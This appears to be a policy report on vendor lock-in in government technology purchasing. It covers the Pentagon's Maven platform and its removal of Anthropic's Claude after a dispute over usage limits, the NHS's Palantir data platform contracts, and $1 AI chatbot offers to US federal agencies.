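### Stable money and dependence on one platform

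The best argument for making Maven a program of record is that a system used in war should not depend on spare funds and informal training. One office is now responsible for it, and managers can plan several years ahead for computing power, maintenance and staff. The former official who worried about security nevertheless supported putting a single manager in charge of connecting the military's command systems, because this would create accountability that had been missing.

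But the designation could also slow Maven down. Stanley told Congress that traditional programs of record are "built for scale" and not for speed, and CDAO has created a separate kind of short, focused project modelled on Maven's early years. Probasco believes Maven grew so quickly because it had very little structure, and would not have done so as a program of record. She considers the new status useful for getting the services to act but not strictly necessary. If she is right, DOD had to give up some flexibility to obtain training and maintenance that the services could have provided anyway.

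The larger worry is dependence on Palantir. Virginia Burger of the Project On Government Oversight told DefenseScoop that the software is now in "as permanent a position as a program can get" within DOD. Feinberg wants Maven at the centre of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the department's plan to connect sensors, weapons and decision-makers across the services. He asked for a study of whether a new office for that plan should permanently house Maven. The former official said that if Palantir made its product the main command platform, "that would lock them in for a decade."

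A budget line alone would not have this effect, since DOD could in principle keep the program and replace the vendor. In practice, what DOD has built around the software makes the vendor hard to replace. Stanley said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). It is now spreading from intelligence into logistics, supply chains, readiness and budget data (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Staff who stop using Maven may have no older system to go back to, unlike the soldiers who tried the IVAS headset.

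DOD has some protection against dependence on Palantir. Palantir agreed to integrate other firms' tools, and in March 2026 it showed an outside AI system sending detections into Maven. The department can therefore replace individual components, as it set out to do in 2026 with Anthropic's language model. But every tool another company connects to Maven also makes the platform more useful and harder to leave. The arrangement creates competition to supply Maven's components but little to supply the platform itself.

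It is also not entirely clear who owns Maven. Terrill calls it a government-owned platform that Palantir developed, while Stanley, in a public demonstration, called the Maven Smart System "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". Both can be right if they are describing different layers of the system. In a 2024 announcement, Palantir described a data environment that the government owns and Palantir operates, while the contracts pay for software licences. If the government left Palantir, it might therefore keep its data but lose the software that makes the data usable. The cost of moving would depend on whether the government also has rights to the links between datasets, the users' corrections and the applications that units have built. NGA's difficulties with data rights suggest that officials should settle these rights before they place large orders under the enterprise agreement.

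DOD could test whether it could replace Palantir by having a second company rebuild a single function, such as the Marines' situation reports, using only data and documents that the government can legally share. The test would cost far less than a second platform and would give officials a realistic price to use in negotiations.

### NATO's purchase

NATO bought its own version almost a year before Feinberg's memo. Its procurement agency completed the purchase in March 2025, and NATO is installing the software in all its operational headquarters, according to Rozouvan (2026) in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*. By March 2026 it was running at the alliance's supreme headquarters in Belgium and at a joint command in the Netherlands. A third command, in Norfolk, Virginia, expected to start using it in April or May.

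Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander at Norfolk, said staff were only "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". He also urged care over how data enters and leaves the system. His remarks suggest that NATO chose a common platform before its headquarters had much experience with it.

The purchase makes military sense because allies that use similar software should be able to share a picture of the battlefield more easily. But it also gives DOD and NATO each a reason to stay with Palantir as long as the other does. If DOD wanted to change platforms, it would have to persuade NATO to move too or pay to keep the two systems connected.

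## Frontier language models at the Pentagon and the removal of Anthropic

DOD kept the Maven Smart System through 2026 but removed Claude, the Anthropic language model that analysts had been using inside it. Anthropic would not drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company's products a supply-chain risk. Six months later, an official said that about 90% of DOD's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models. The move is the most direct evidence so far of what it takes to switch language model vendors, although DOD has published very little about it.

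### Four agreements, one model on classified networks

In July 2025, DOD chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to supply frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. Each award was worth up to $200 million (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question. DOD did not say which missions the workflows would support. Albon calls the awards contracts, but they were prototype OTAs, so each company could negotiate its own terms.

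DOD now had agreements with four suppliers, but Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified networks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed*. DOD had begun using Claude in military operations in 2024, before the awards, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

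Even after a company wins an award, its model needs servers cleared for secret data and an authorization to operate on them before it can run on a classified network. Staff also need software through which to use it. Anthropic got all of this through partners. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that Palantir would offer Claude inside its platform, hosted on Amazon's cloud in an environment already cleared for secret data. Many analysts already worked in Palantir's software, so Claude reached them as a component of it.

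The other three companies took much longer to get that far. In June 2026, almost eleven months after the awards, DOD was still testing their models for classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). Progress was slow even on GenAI.mil, the portal DOD opened in December 2025 to give its staff chatbots for unclassified work. The portal started with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), more than 13 months after their makers had signed agreements.

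DOD depended on Claude because the model was part of another vendor's cleared and widely used platform. The $200 million agreement with Anthropic did not create that dependence, and DOD was able to cancel it quickly. Although DOD had agreements with four competing companies, analysts on secret networks had only one model to use.

### The dispute over lawful use

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "mass surveillance of Americans" and on "lethal autonomous warfare". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives an appeals court's account of the dispute. In January 2026, Hegseth told DOD to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February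 26.

The next day, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

DOD argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the military can carry out with software it has bought. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Media reports in the court record link the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro,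 on January 3, and name Palantir as the contractor.

Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Fortune (2026), Amodei argued that the two limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

The two sides disagreed mainly about who interprets a limit, for example who decides whether a particular search through Americans' data amounts to mass surveillance. DOD could reasonably fear that if the decision is left to the vendor, commanders may learn during an operation that the vendor objects. However, a limit that DOD interprets for itself restrains it very little. A written procedure for settling such questions in advance might have helped, but by late February the two sides were arguing about whether there should be any limits at all.

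DOD's preferred wording also has a weakness. "Any lawful use" ties the limit to the law, so a new statute or a new interpretation by government lawyers can widen the model's permitted uses without a contract change. The wording also doesn't address whether the model performs well enough for a particular use. A language model may fail too often at some lawful uses, and once the vendor's limits are gone, DOD's own testing has to identify those uses.

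### Two designations, two courts

No US company had received such a designation before, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by SpaceWar. Earlier targets were companies from adversary countries, such as China's Huawei. DOD issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both on March 9. The cases went to different courts, which reached different results.

The first designation rested on a defense procurement statute, section 3252 of Title 10. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California ruled provisionally for Anthropic on March 26 and set the designation aside on August 27. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, in Lin's view, DOD can decide that Anthropic's limits make Claude the wrong product and buy another one, but it cannot respond to that disagreement by telling agencies to cut ties with the company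 and barring contractors from unrelated business with it. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, since they had kept seeking a contract with the company immediately afterwards.

The second designation used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress assigned cases under that act to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. On April 8 the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how DOD obtained AI during a war. Anthropic had estimated that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of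 dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary and docket.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld this designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The two judges in the majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but said it shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and DOD cannot use an old version forever. They also rejected the argument that DOD was punishing Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In their reading, DOD excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

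Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying she thought that "manipulate" must mean something deliberately subversive because the statute lists it with words such as "sabotage". She wrote that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

The rulings do not formally conflict. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. For now, however, Claude remains excluded for DOD's suppliers under the broader law.

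Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the full court sometimes intervenes.

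### Moving the classified work

In March there were good reasons to expect that replacing Claude would be slow and painful. Scientific American reported that staff would have to disconnect Claude from each system piece by piece, and that any replacement would need security reviews before it handled classified data. An expert it interviewed called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Users who had spent months getting used to Claude's mistakes would also have to learn how a new model tends to fail. Maven contained several prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to The Jerusalem Post, which cited Reuters.

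The war with Iran made an immediate stop harder still. According to McNamee, who cites two Washington Post sources, the military kept using Claude inside Maven during the campaign while it waited for a replacement. DOD's orders allowed this by requiring Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, but they also forbade other contractors to use it in defense work. Anthropic told the court that these requirements were contradictory. Six more months of wartime use are hard to explain if Claude itself was dangerous, but they make sense if DOD was concerned about what Anthropic might do in a later dispute.

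The public record of the move in 2026 looks like this:

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gives the military six months | Public order |
| Early March | Claude still runs inside Maven during the Iran campaign | Unnamed sources |
| March 6 | DOD's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days | Court opinion |
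| March 20 | A colonel says the Marine Corps will not use Claude in Maven | Named officer |
| June 8 | DOD is testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models for classified systems | Press report |
| Unknown, "months" before September 10 | Maven and other Palantir work finishes moving | Michael's statement |
| September 10 | About 90% of classified work has moved | Michael's statement |
| October 5 | DOD has stopped using Anthropic's tools | BBC report |

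Colonel Arlon Smith made the March 20 remark in an interview with Janes. Michael gave his figures to a group of reporters, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carries BBC News Mundo's report on the end of the move.

By this account, DOD missed its own 180-day deadline of September 2, since about a tenth of the work still used Claude eight days later. DOD may have granted extensions, and the delay is small for a department of its size. Maven seems to have changed models sooner than the rest. If "months ago" means at least two months, it had switched by early July, about four months after the removal order.

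That is quick compared with the mainframe replacements of the 1970s. But Michael did not say whether the 90% measured users, applications, computing time or contracts, and the share would probably differ for each. The last 10% may have been the hardest, since offices tend to move the easy things first.

### What the move cost

DOD has not published the cost of the move and declined to discuss the details with Scientific American. Part of the cost may never appear in a migration budget. For instance, if Palantir rewrote Maven's prompts under existing contracts, DOD would have paid through licences and staff time. DOD probably also paid for two sets of models during the changeover, a kind of overlap that agencies mostly left out of their plans when they replaced mainframes.

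Little is known about repeated testing either. Tech Times reported that tests were under way in June, but DOD has not said which tests the replacements had to pass, whether these were the same tests Claude had passed, or whether any model failed. Security approval alone would not show whether a model summarizes intelligence accurately. DOD had a deadline, a war and a public quarrel with Anthropic, which gave officials reason to settle for an adequate replacement. That does not mean they lowered their standards, but outsiders have no way to check.

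The only evidence on performance is Michael's word that the change has "been great". He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. This may be true, but it mixes a comparison of suppliers with a comparison of older and newer models. Models were improving quickly in 2026, so a ChatGPT version released that summer could easily beat the Claude version DOD had used since the winter, even if OpenAI was not the better supplier. Users' preferences also do not measure accuracy, as with Maven itself. Michael, who had written the memorandum against Anthropic, had an obvious interest in the move going well.

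One anonymous official gave Vincent the opposite impression, saying that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Most of that difference may have nothing to do with the model. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not connect to other software, build agents or work inside an email inbox. However, a Navy photograph from July shows a GenAI.mil team training sailors to build agents, so access may vary between offices. An agency can lose far more productivity through a restricted setup than through its choice of model, and this would have been true with Claude too.

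DOD could settle much of the argument by testing the old and new models on the same few hundred past intelligence questions with known answers and publishing only the error rates. If it saved Claude's earlier outputs, it could make the comparison without using Claude again.

### The model went, the platform stayed

The removal supports the view that language models are easier to replace than the platforms around them. DOD changed the model inside Maven within months, during a war, and Maven's users kept their maps, data connections and permissions. Language models are easier to swap because they take in and produce ordinary text. A new model may need different prompts, but it does not need its own copy of Maven's data.

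The case is weaker evidence than it looks because DOD did not try to replace Palantir at the same time, and nobody knows how long that would take. Several conditions also made this move easier than most. The president and the defense secretary gave the order, so no office could delay it to protect its budget. Three companies with comparable models already had agreements with DOD. Anthropic did not withdraw, and Claude remained available while DOD prepared replacements. Amodei said it was a priority that troops should not be "deprived of important tools" during combat. A civilian agency whose vendor went bankrupt or withdrew under the terms of an OTA might not have time to prepare a replacement.

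The removal is also weak evidence of how switching costs affect an ordinary purchase. Hegseth dropped Anthropic because of the contract term, not because a rival had a better product or price, and he seems to have been willing to accept high switching costs to be rid of it. His decision shows only that he thought escaping the term was worth those costs. An office weighing a 10% better model against months of new approvals could still decide to stay.

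Palantir probably ended up in a stronger position. DOD needed the company to integrate new models into Maven, and users can now treat those models as interchangeable parts of Palantir's product.

### Several models at once

Michael said that, regardless of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model". If that model had fallen behind its rivals, the military would have been stuck with it. DOD's policy is now to have several models available, on the grounds that the leading model changes every month or even every week.

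The policy should make it easier to switch models if staff use more than one. An approved model that nobody has connected to their systems is of little help in an emergency, as the year after the July 2025 awards showed. An office could stay ready to switch by running a share of its daily work on a second model.

Using several models also adds to the testing work. A unit that uses three models for ten tasks has thirty combinations to test, and each update changes some of them. If the number of testers stays the same, each model gets less attention. Testing only a few important tasks thoroughly on every model seems the better use of limited staff, though it leaves gaps in the testing of other tasks.

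Having several models to choose from does not give DOD a choice of safety terms, because "any lawful use" is meant to apply to all of them. The list of approved vendors also depends on more than quality. On September 3, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the Trump administration was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. If a later secretary readmits the company, DOD will have to decide whether Claude's old approvals still count.

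### Can a vendor's safety limits survive?

Anthropic's limits applied at DOD only as long as the company remained a supplier. DOD left despite Anthropic's apparent bargaining power. Anthropic was the sole supplier on classified networks, and DOD had no replacement ready and was about to need the product in a war. The difficulty of switching kept Anthropic in place for several more months, but DOD made no concession.

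This case complicates the argument that lower switching costs make AI safer. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a vendor monitors better and does more to prevent harm when its buyer can leave. But the model assumes that the buyer wants less harm. Here the vendor wanted the restriction and the buyer wanted it gone, so DOD's ability to leave worked against the restriction. Easy switching gives the buyer more power, and the effect on safety depends on how the buyer uses it.

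Because of the designation, a vendor deciding whether to insist on a safety limit now has to consider the risk of losing other customers as well as the Pentagon. A company of Anthropic's size could bear losing an agreement worth at most $200 million. Losing defense contractors as customers is much worse, and some of them left before any court had ruled. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction, while Microsoft said it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense.

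Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation of its own. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of the companies whose models DOD was testing, filed in their personal capacities a brief supporting Anthropic. The industry group CCIA, which had also backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

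Vendors might respond by training their models to refuse certain tasks instead of restricting those tasks by contract. The majority's reasoning could also apply to this. If training a model to behave a certain way can count as manipulating it, and good intentions are no defense, then a vendor whose new version refuses a military task might face the same designation. No court has ruled on such a case, and ordinary safety training that DOD knows about and accepts would be much easier to defend than a refusal it did not expect.

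Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its limits, because Lin's ruling leaves DOD free to choose another vendor for exactly the reason it gave in February. The lawsuits are about whether the government can punish a company beyond refusing to buy from it. That still matters for safety, because a vendor that risks losing only the sale can refuse more often. But if every vendor accepts "any lawful use", the remaining limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons will be those that Congress enacts or DOD sets for itself.

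## England's health data platform

Ministers in England have had to decide whether to replace a Palantir platform itself, whereas the Pentagon could change language models within months because its Palantir platform stayed in place. The National Health Service (NHS) started using the company's Foundry software in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for £1. Paid contracts followed, and in November 2023 a group led by Palantir won a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years. In November 2026 the government extended that contract to 2029, although two parliamentary committees had urged ministers to end it.

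### From £1 to £330 million

Palantir was in touch with NHS leaders before the pandemic. In January 2020, about ten of its staff demonstrated its software to five NHS experts in San Francisco, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021). Two months later Foundry was running the NHS Covid-19 data store, which combined records from many health and care organisations. Computing's *NHS data contract gives Palantir access to medical records of Covid-19 patients* reported the £1 charge, and noted that another company, Faculty, received more than £1 million for AI services. The £1 figure comes from press reports, whereas contract notices give values for the later purchases:

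| Start | Purchase | Value | How the NHS chose Palantir |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Emergency use of Foundry | £1 | Emergency contract |
| June 2020 | Trial of four months, with an option for two more | £0.9 million to £1.5 million | Direct award from a framework |
| December 2020 | Two-year contract, later extended to June 2023 | £23.5 million before the extension | Comparison of framework suppliers, with no published tender |
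| June 2023 | Twelve-month transition contract | About £25 million | No competition |
| November 2023 | Federated Data Platform | Up to £330 million | Open tender |

A framework is a list of approved suppliers from which public bodies can order without a full tender, much like GSA's existing contracts in the United States. Two notices on Contracts Finder, the government's contract register, cover the June 2020 trial. One lists £1 million to £1.5 million for a trial ending on December 11 (Contracts Finder, 2020), and the other lists £908,333 for work to September 30. They may describe the same purchase. The NHS's digital unit called it a "direct award", according to Digital Health News' *NHS signs new four-month contract with private tech firm Palantir* (2020).

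In the trial notice, which Tussell's *Provision of data management platform* (2020) reproduces, officials promised "a full procurement" for long-term support. Instead, they spoke to shortlisted suppliers on the same framework (Digital Health News, *NHS seeks supplier to continue Palantir's work on Covid-19 data store*), which did not require them to publish a tender (Digital Health News, *Palantir awarded £23m deal to continue work on NHS Covid-19 Data Store* (2020)). They then gave Palantir a two-year contract, listed on Contracts Finder at £23.5 million. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged the data store deals and counts the result as a success, but UKAuthority's *NHS England awards new contract to Palantir* reports that the contract ran its full term and longer.

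The June 2023 contract was meant to help the NHS leave Palantir's Foundry. NHS England, which runs the service nationally, wanted to move its Covid-19 and waiting-list products safely to whichever supplier won the new platform, so it had reason to pay for an overlap between the old and new systems. City AM's *NHS* reports that Palantir received the £25 million contract without competition. Stotles' *Palantir Foundry Transition & Exit Contract* reproduces a notice that calls the contract a separate procurement. If officials therefore left its cost out of the bid comparison, they helped Palantir's rivals.

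Palantir then won the platform contract against bidders including Oracle and IBM, according to Digital Health News' *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023). The contract is worth up to £330 million, depending on how many hospitals join. Contracts Finder (2024) values it at £182.2 million and gives an end date of February 15, 2027, so the £182.2 million probably covers only the first term. NHS England says that term ends in March 2027.

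### What Palantir had by the time of the competition

NHS England's *Contract explainer* defends the 2023 award as an open process, stating that any eligible supplier could bid, that many assessors scored the offers against clear criteria, and that no single person made the choice. Palantir could still have had a large advantage. Greenstein found that federal agencies tended to choose their existing mainframe vendor even when rivals could bid.

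Palantir had been supplying the NHS for more than three years by then. Its engineers had connected Foundry to national data, and NHS staff had been using Foundry dashboards since 2020. Working inside the NHS also let the company learn how hospitals work, which a rival would have had to learn from outside.

Results from hospitals probably helped Palantir too. In a statement on the award (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2023), a minister reported that a new discharge tool had helped one hospital trust cut unnecessary days for long-stay patients by 36%. The chief executives of all 42 regional care boards had signed a statement supporting the procurement. If the discharge tool ran on Foundry, Palantir could point to results inside the NHS that no newcomer could match. The bidders' scores on each criterion would be the best test of this advantage, especially where earlier NHS work would help.

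Buying without a competition was easy to defend in March 2020, when the NHS needed the data within days, but harder to defend in December. The later platform procurement took more than 15 months, so a similar one started alongside the June 2020 trial would have finished around September 2021. A contract of about a year could have covered the time until then. The NHS instead signed a two-year contract and then extended it, and Palantir kept gaining experience before any open competition.

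### Control of the data and control of the platform

The NHS has stronger data rights than many of the American agencies that GAO examined. It decides how Palantir may process patient data, and the contract forbids the company to sell that data or train AI models on it. The NHS can export its data at any time. It owns the products it pays for, though Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry. The NHS also owns the canonical data model, a common set of definitions for things such as patients, beds and appointments. NHS England has published the model on GitHub so that other suppliers can work with it, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025).

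These rights protect patients and would help a new supplier, but what runs on Foundry would still need rebuilding. At a hearing in June 2026, Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault (Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). A hospital that moves to another vault can take its belongings but must leave behind some of the tools it used to build them. Nigel Shadbolt of the Open Data Institute advised MPs to obtain a warranty that the data model contains none of Palantir's intellectual property.

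Hennessy also agreed that the organisations with the weakest systems before the platform are now most at risk of staying locked in. They gain the most from a ready-made product and have the fewest alternatives. Greater Manchester's care board built its system, which includes family doctors' records, from components it can replace one at a time, but the area's hospitals use the national platform.

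In July 2025, an MP asked whether NHS England had tested moving its data structures and dashboards to another vendor's platform. The minister replied that developers had built the products with open-source tools such as Python and Spark (Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025)). Open tools should make a move cheaper, but NHS England would need to try one to find out by how much.

### Checks before and after the commitment

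NHS England states that it tested bidders' data security at every stage of the competition, so at least this check came before the award. It bought separate privacy technology from IQVIA in November 2023, the same month it chose Palantir (NHS England's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)*). The timing is less clear for the original data store. NHS England's *Data protection impact assessment NHS Covid datastore* (2022) describes the store as a proposal, which suggests that officials began the assessment early, but it doesn't show whether they finished before Palantir started work.

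A later privacy assessment listed NHS staff as users of the system that passes data from hospitals to the national platform, but wrongly left out authorised contractors, who also had access. Martin Wrigley, an MP, told the June hearing that Palantir engineers had administrator access and that nobody had consulted the National Data Guardian, the official adviser on patient confidentiality. The health minister Preet Kaur Gill apologised and said that all access was logged, time-limited and for a legitimate purpose. Ayub Bhayat, an NHS England official, added that the website had described the access correctly since January 2024. Even so, the assessment probably did not weigh the risks of giving contractors access, because it left them out.

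The independent evaluation of benefits came much too late for the first renewal decision. NHS England hired a team from Imperial College London in February 2026, almost two years after the platform contract began. The team will deliver its final report in 2029. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health research group, suspected that awarding the evaluation contract had taken longer than planned. The delay also makes the evaluation harder, because 117 of England's 134 acute hospital trusts were using the platform by March 2026, leaving few for comparison. Imperial can still compare trusts that joined early with those that joined later, if the older records are good enough.

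### Adoption and reported benefits

By June 2026, 139 trusts of all kinds were using the platform and 170 had signed up, along with 35 of the 36 care boards. Bhayat told MPs that the contract required 100 trusts by the end of its second year, which the program exceeded. It is less clear whether the program met a separate target of 85% by March 2026. A minister said in February that this meant 85% of all NHS trusts (Parallel Parliament's *NHS Trusts* (2026)), but Bhayat said it covered only acute trusts, of which the program had reached 87%. One MP counted 205 hospital and other specialist providers in total, and 85% of those would be about 174.

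Rob Thompson, the chief digital officer for the NHS, took the number of trusts that had joined the platform as a sign that they wanted or needed it. But planning guidance from October 2025 said trusts "should" adopt it. Officials later said that trusts with better tools could keep them, but many trusts may have joined because they thought they had to.

The platform's claimed benefits are less well supported than its adoption figures. A government report projected benefits of £777 million (Parallel Parliament's *NHS*), while a minister spoke in April 2026 of up to £2.4 billion over time. Gill credited the platform with helping 100,000 patients to have procedures. But according to Foxglove's *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026), NHS England has admitted that it cannot show "cause and effect".

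Waiting lists are an especially poor measure. Hennessy explained that software can shorten a list by finding people who have died or already had treatment, without anyone else being seen sooner. MPs at the hearing disagreed about what one newspaper figure meant. One said that Chelsea and Westminster hospital had cut its outpatient list by 84%, and another said that the hospital accounted for 84% of the whole program's benefit.

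Foxglove found that about a third of trusts using the platform's tools were performing fewer operations than before. Staff shortages or strikes could also have caused the drop, so it does not show that the software failed. Neither critics nor supporters have a good estimate of what would have happened without the software.

### The chance to leave in 2027

The contract commits NHS England to three years, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more. People call the option to stop in March 2027 "the break clause" (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if it would not extend.

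The NHS could legally leave the contract in 2027, but it had not prepared to, and that deadline left far too little time to choose a replacement. If a new procurement took 15 months again, officials would have had to begin by December 2025 to have a supplier in March 2027. In June 2026 they were still reviewing the contract and expected to finish in early autumn. Bhayat said newer procurement law might allow a faster process, but he could not say whether a new supplier would be ready.

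Two parliamentary committees pressed ministers to leave Palantir anyway. On June 3, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged them to end the contract and either build a replacement or find a British supplier (*MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). The health committee then wrote asking for an alternative by spring, according to Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*. Gill had told the health committee that the NHS was "not locked into Palantir", and pointed out that the government had already stopped using the company for its Homes for Ukraine scheme. Thompson was more cautious, saying that a change of supplier could take one to three years and that the NHS would have to stop developing the old platform while the new one caught up.

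Keeping Palantir also has a disadvantage. In September the new health innovation minister, James Frith, told MPs that mistrust of the company was leading patients to opt out of data sharing, with about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months (Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). Each opt-out makes NHS data slightly less complete for research and planning, whichever company runs the platform.

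The government's review concluded that switching within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). Hegarty objects that the contract obliges Palantir to keep the service running for up to 24 months after the contract ends. If that reading is right, the NHS could have given notice and had up to two years, rather than four months, to hold a competition and switch suppliers. Development might have stopped during that time, as Thompson warned, but the NHS will face the same problem whenever it leaves Palantir.

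On November 16, Frith announced a two-year extension of Palantir's NHS contract, calling it "a bridge, not the destination". *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new procurement will begin in the second half of 2027, take about 18 months and emphasise open standards. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid. That morning, Palantir's chief lobbyist had told MPs that the company would use the time to position itself for future contracts (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*).

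The new timetable is also tight. A procurement that starts in July 2027 would end in January 2029, two months before the extension runs out. One that starts after September would end too late. Moving to a new supplier could then take another one to three years. Unless NHS England starts earlier, it will probably need either Palantir's exit support or the remaining one-year extensions, which run to March 2031. Imperial's final report could arrive after officials choose the next supplier, so they would need interim findings before writing the tender.

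As with Maven, a trial rebuild of one product, such as a discharge tool, would give an estimate of the cost of switching suppliers. NHS England could run the trial during the contract extension, using the published data model, and share the results with bidders.

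## Free and nearly free AI in federal agencies and US cities

In August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began offering their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1 or less, a close parallel to Palantir's £1 contract with the NHS. The offers came through OneGov, a program in which GSA, the government's central buyer, negotiates one set of terms with a technology company for all agencies. An agency could accept by ordering on an existing contract, without inviting rivals to bid. City employees get AI just as easily, often with a purchasing card or for free.

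### Chatbots for a dollar

GSA first added ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of approved vendors with preset prices. The $1 ChatGPT offer followed a day later, according to GovExec's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). GAO notes in its review of AI purchases that orders following the schedule's rules count as "full and open competition". Official records may therefore list an agency's ChatGPT order as competitive even if the agency never compared ChatGPT with another chatbot.

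An agency paid $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise. MeriTalk's *GSA OneGov Lines Up $1 Pricing on ChatGPT for Feds* reports that OpenAI added 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. The offer did not include the API, which programmers use to build a model into their own software (The Decoder's *OpenAI is offering ChatGPT Enterprise to U.S. government agencies*). Staff could ask the chatbot questions, but the offer did not let an agency build OpenAI's models into, for example, its benefits system.

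The Claude offer covered only the Haiku and Sonnet models, according to the *OneGov Initiative* page of Carahsoft, the reseller. FedScoop has described the price as $1 per user, but Carahsoft lists it as $1 per organisation. Google's offer included cloud services as well as a chatbot.

GSA's *Buy SI*, a page that now calls AI "super intelligence", gives the terms in force in late November 2026. The main offers changed as follows:

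| Product | Price in 2025 | When that price ended or will end | Price in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | September 30, 2026 | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per organisation | October 31, 2026, after extensions | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | February 2027, after extensions | $0.47 per agency |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | $0.42 per agency |

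GSA (2025) announced that the Gemini price would hold through 2026, but by the following August agencies expected it to end on September 30. Google then extended it to November 15, and later to February.

*Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wakeman, 2025) reported that Ask Sage, a company that helps organisations use AI, filed early protests with GAO. Ask Sage argued that the two agreements avoided competition, broke security and pricing rules and would lead to lock-in. The ChatGPT offer nevertheless ran its full term.

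### What happened at renewal

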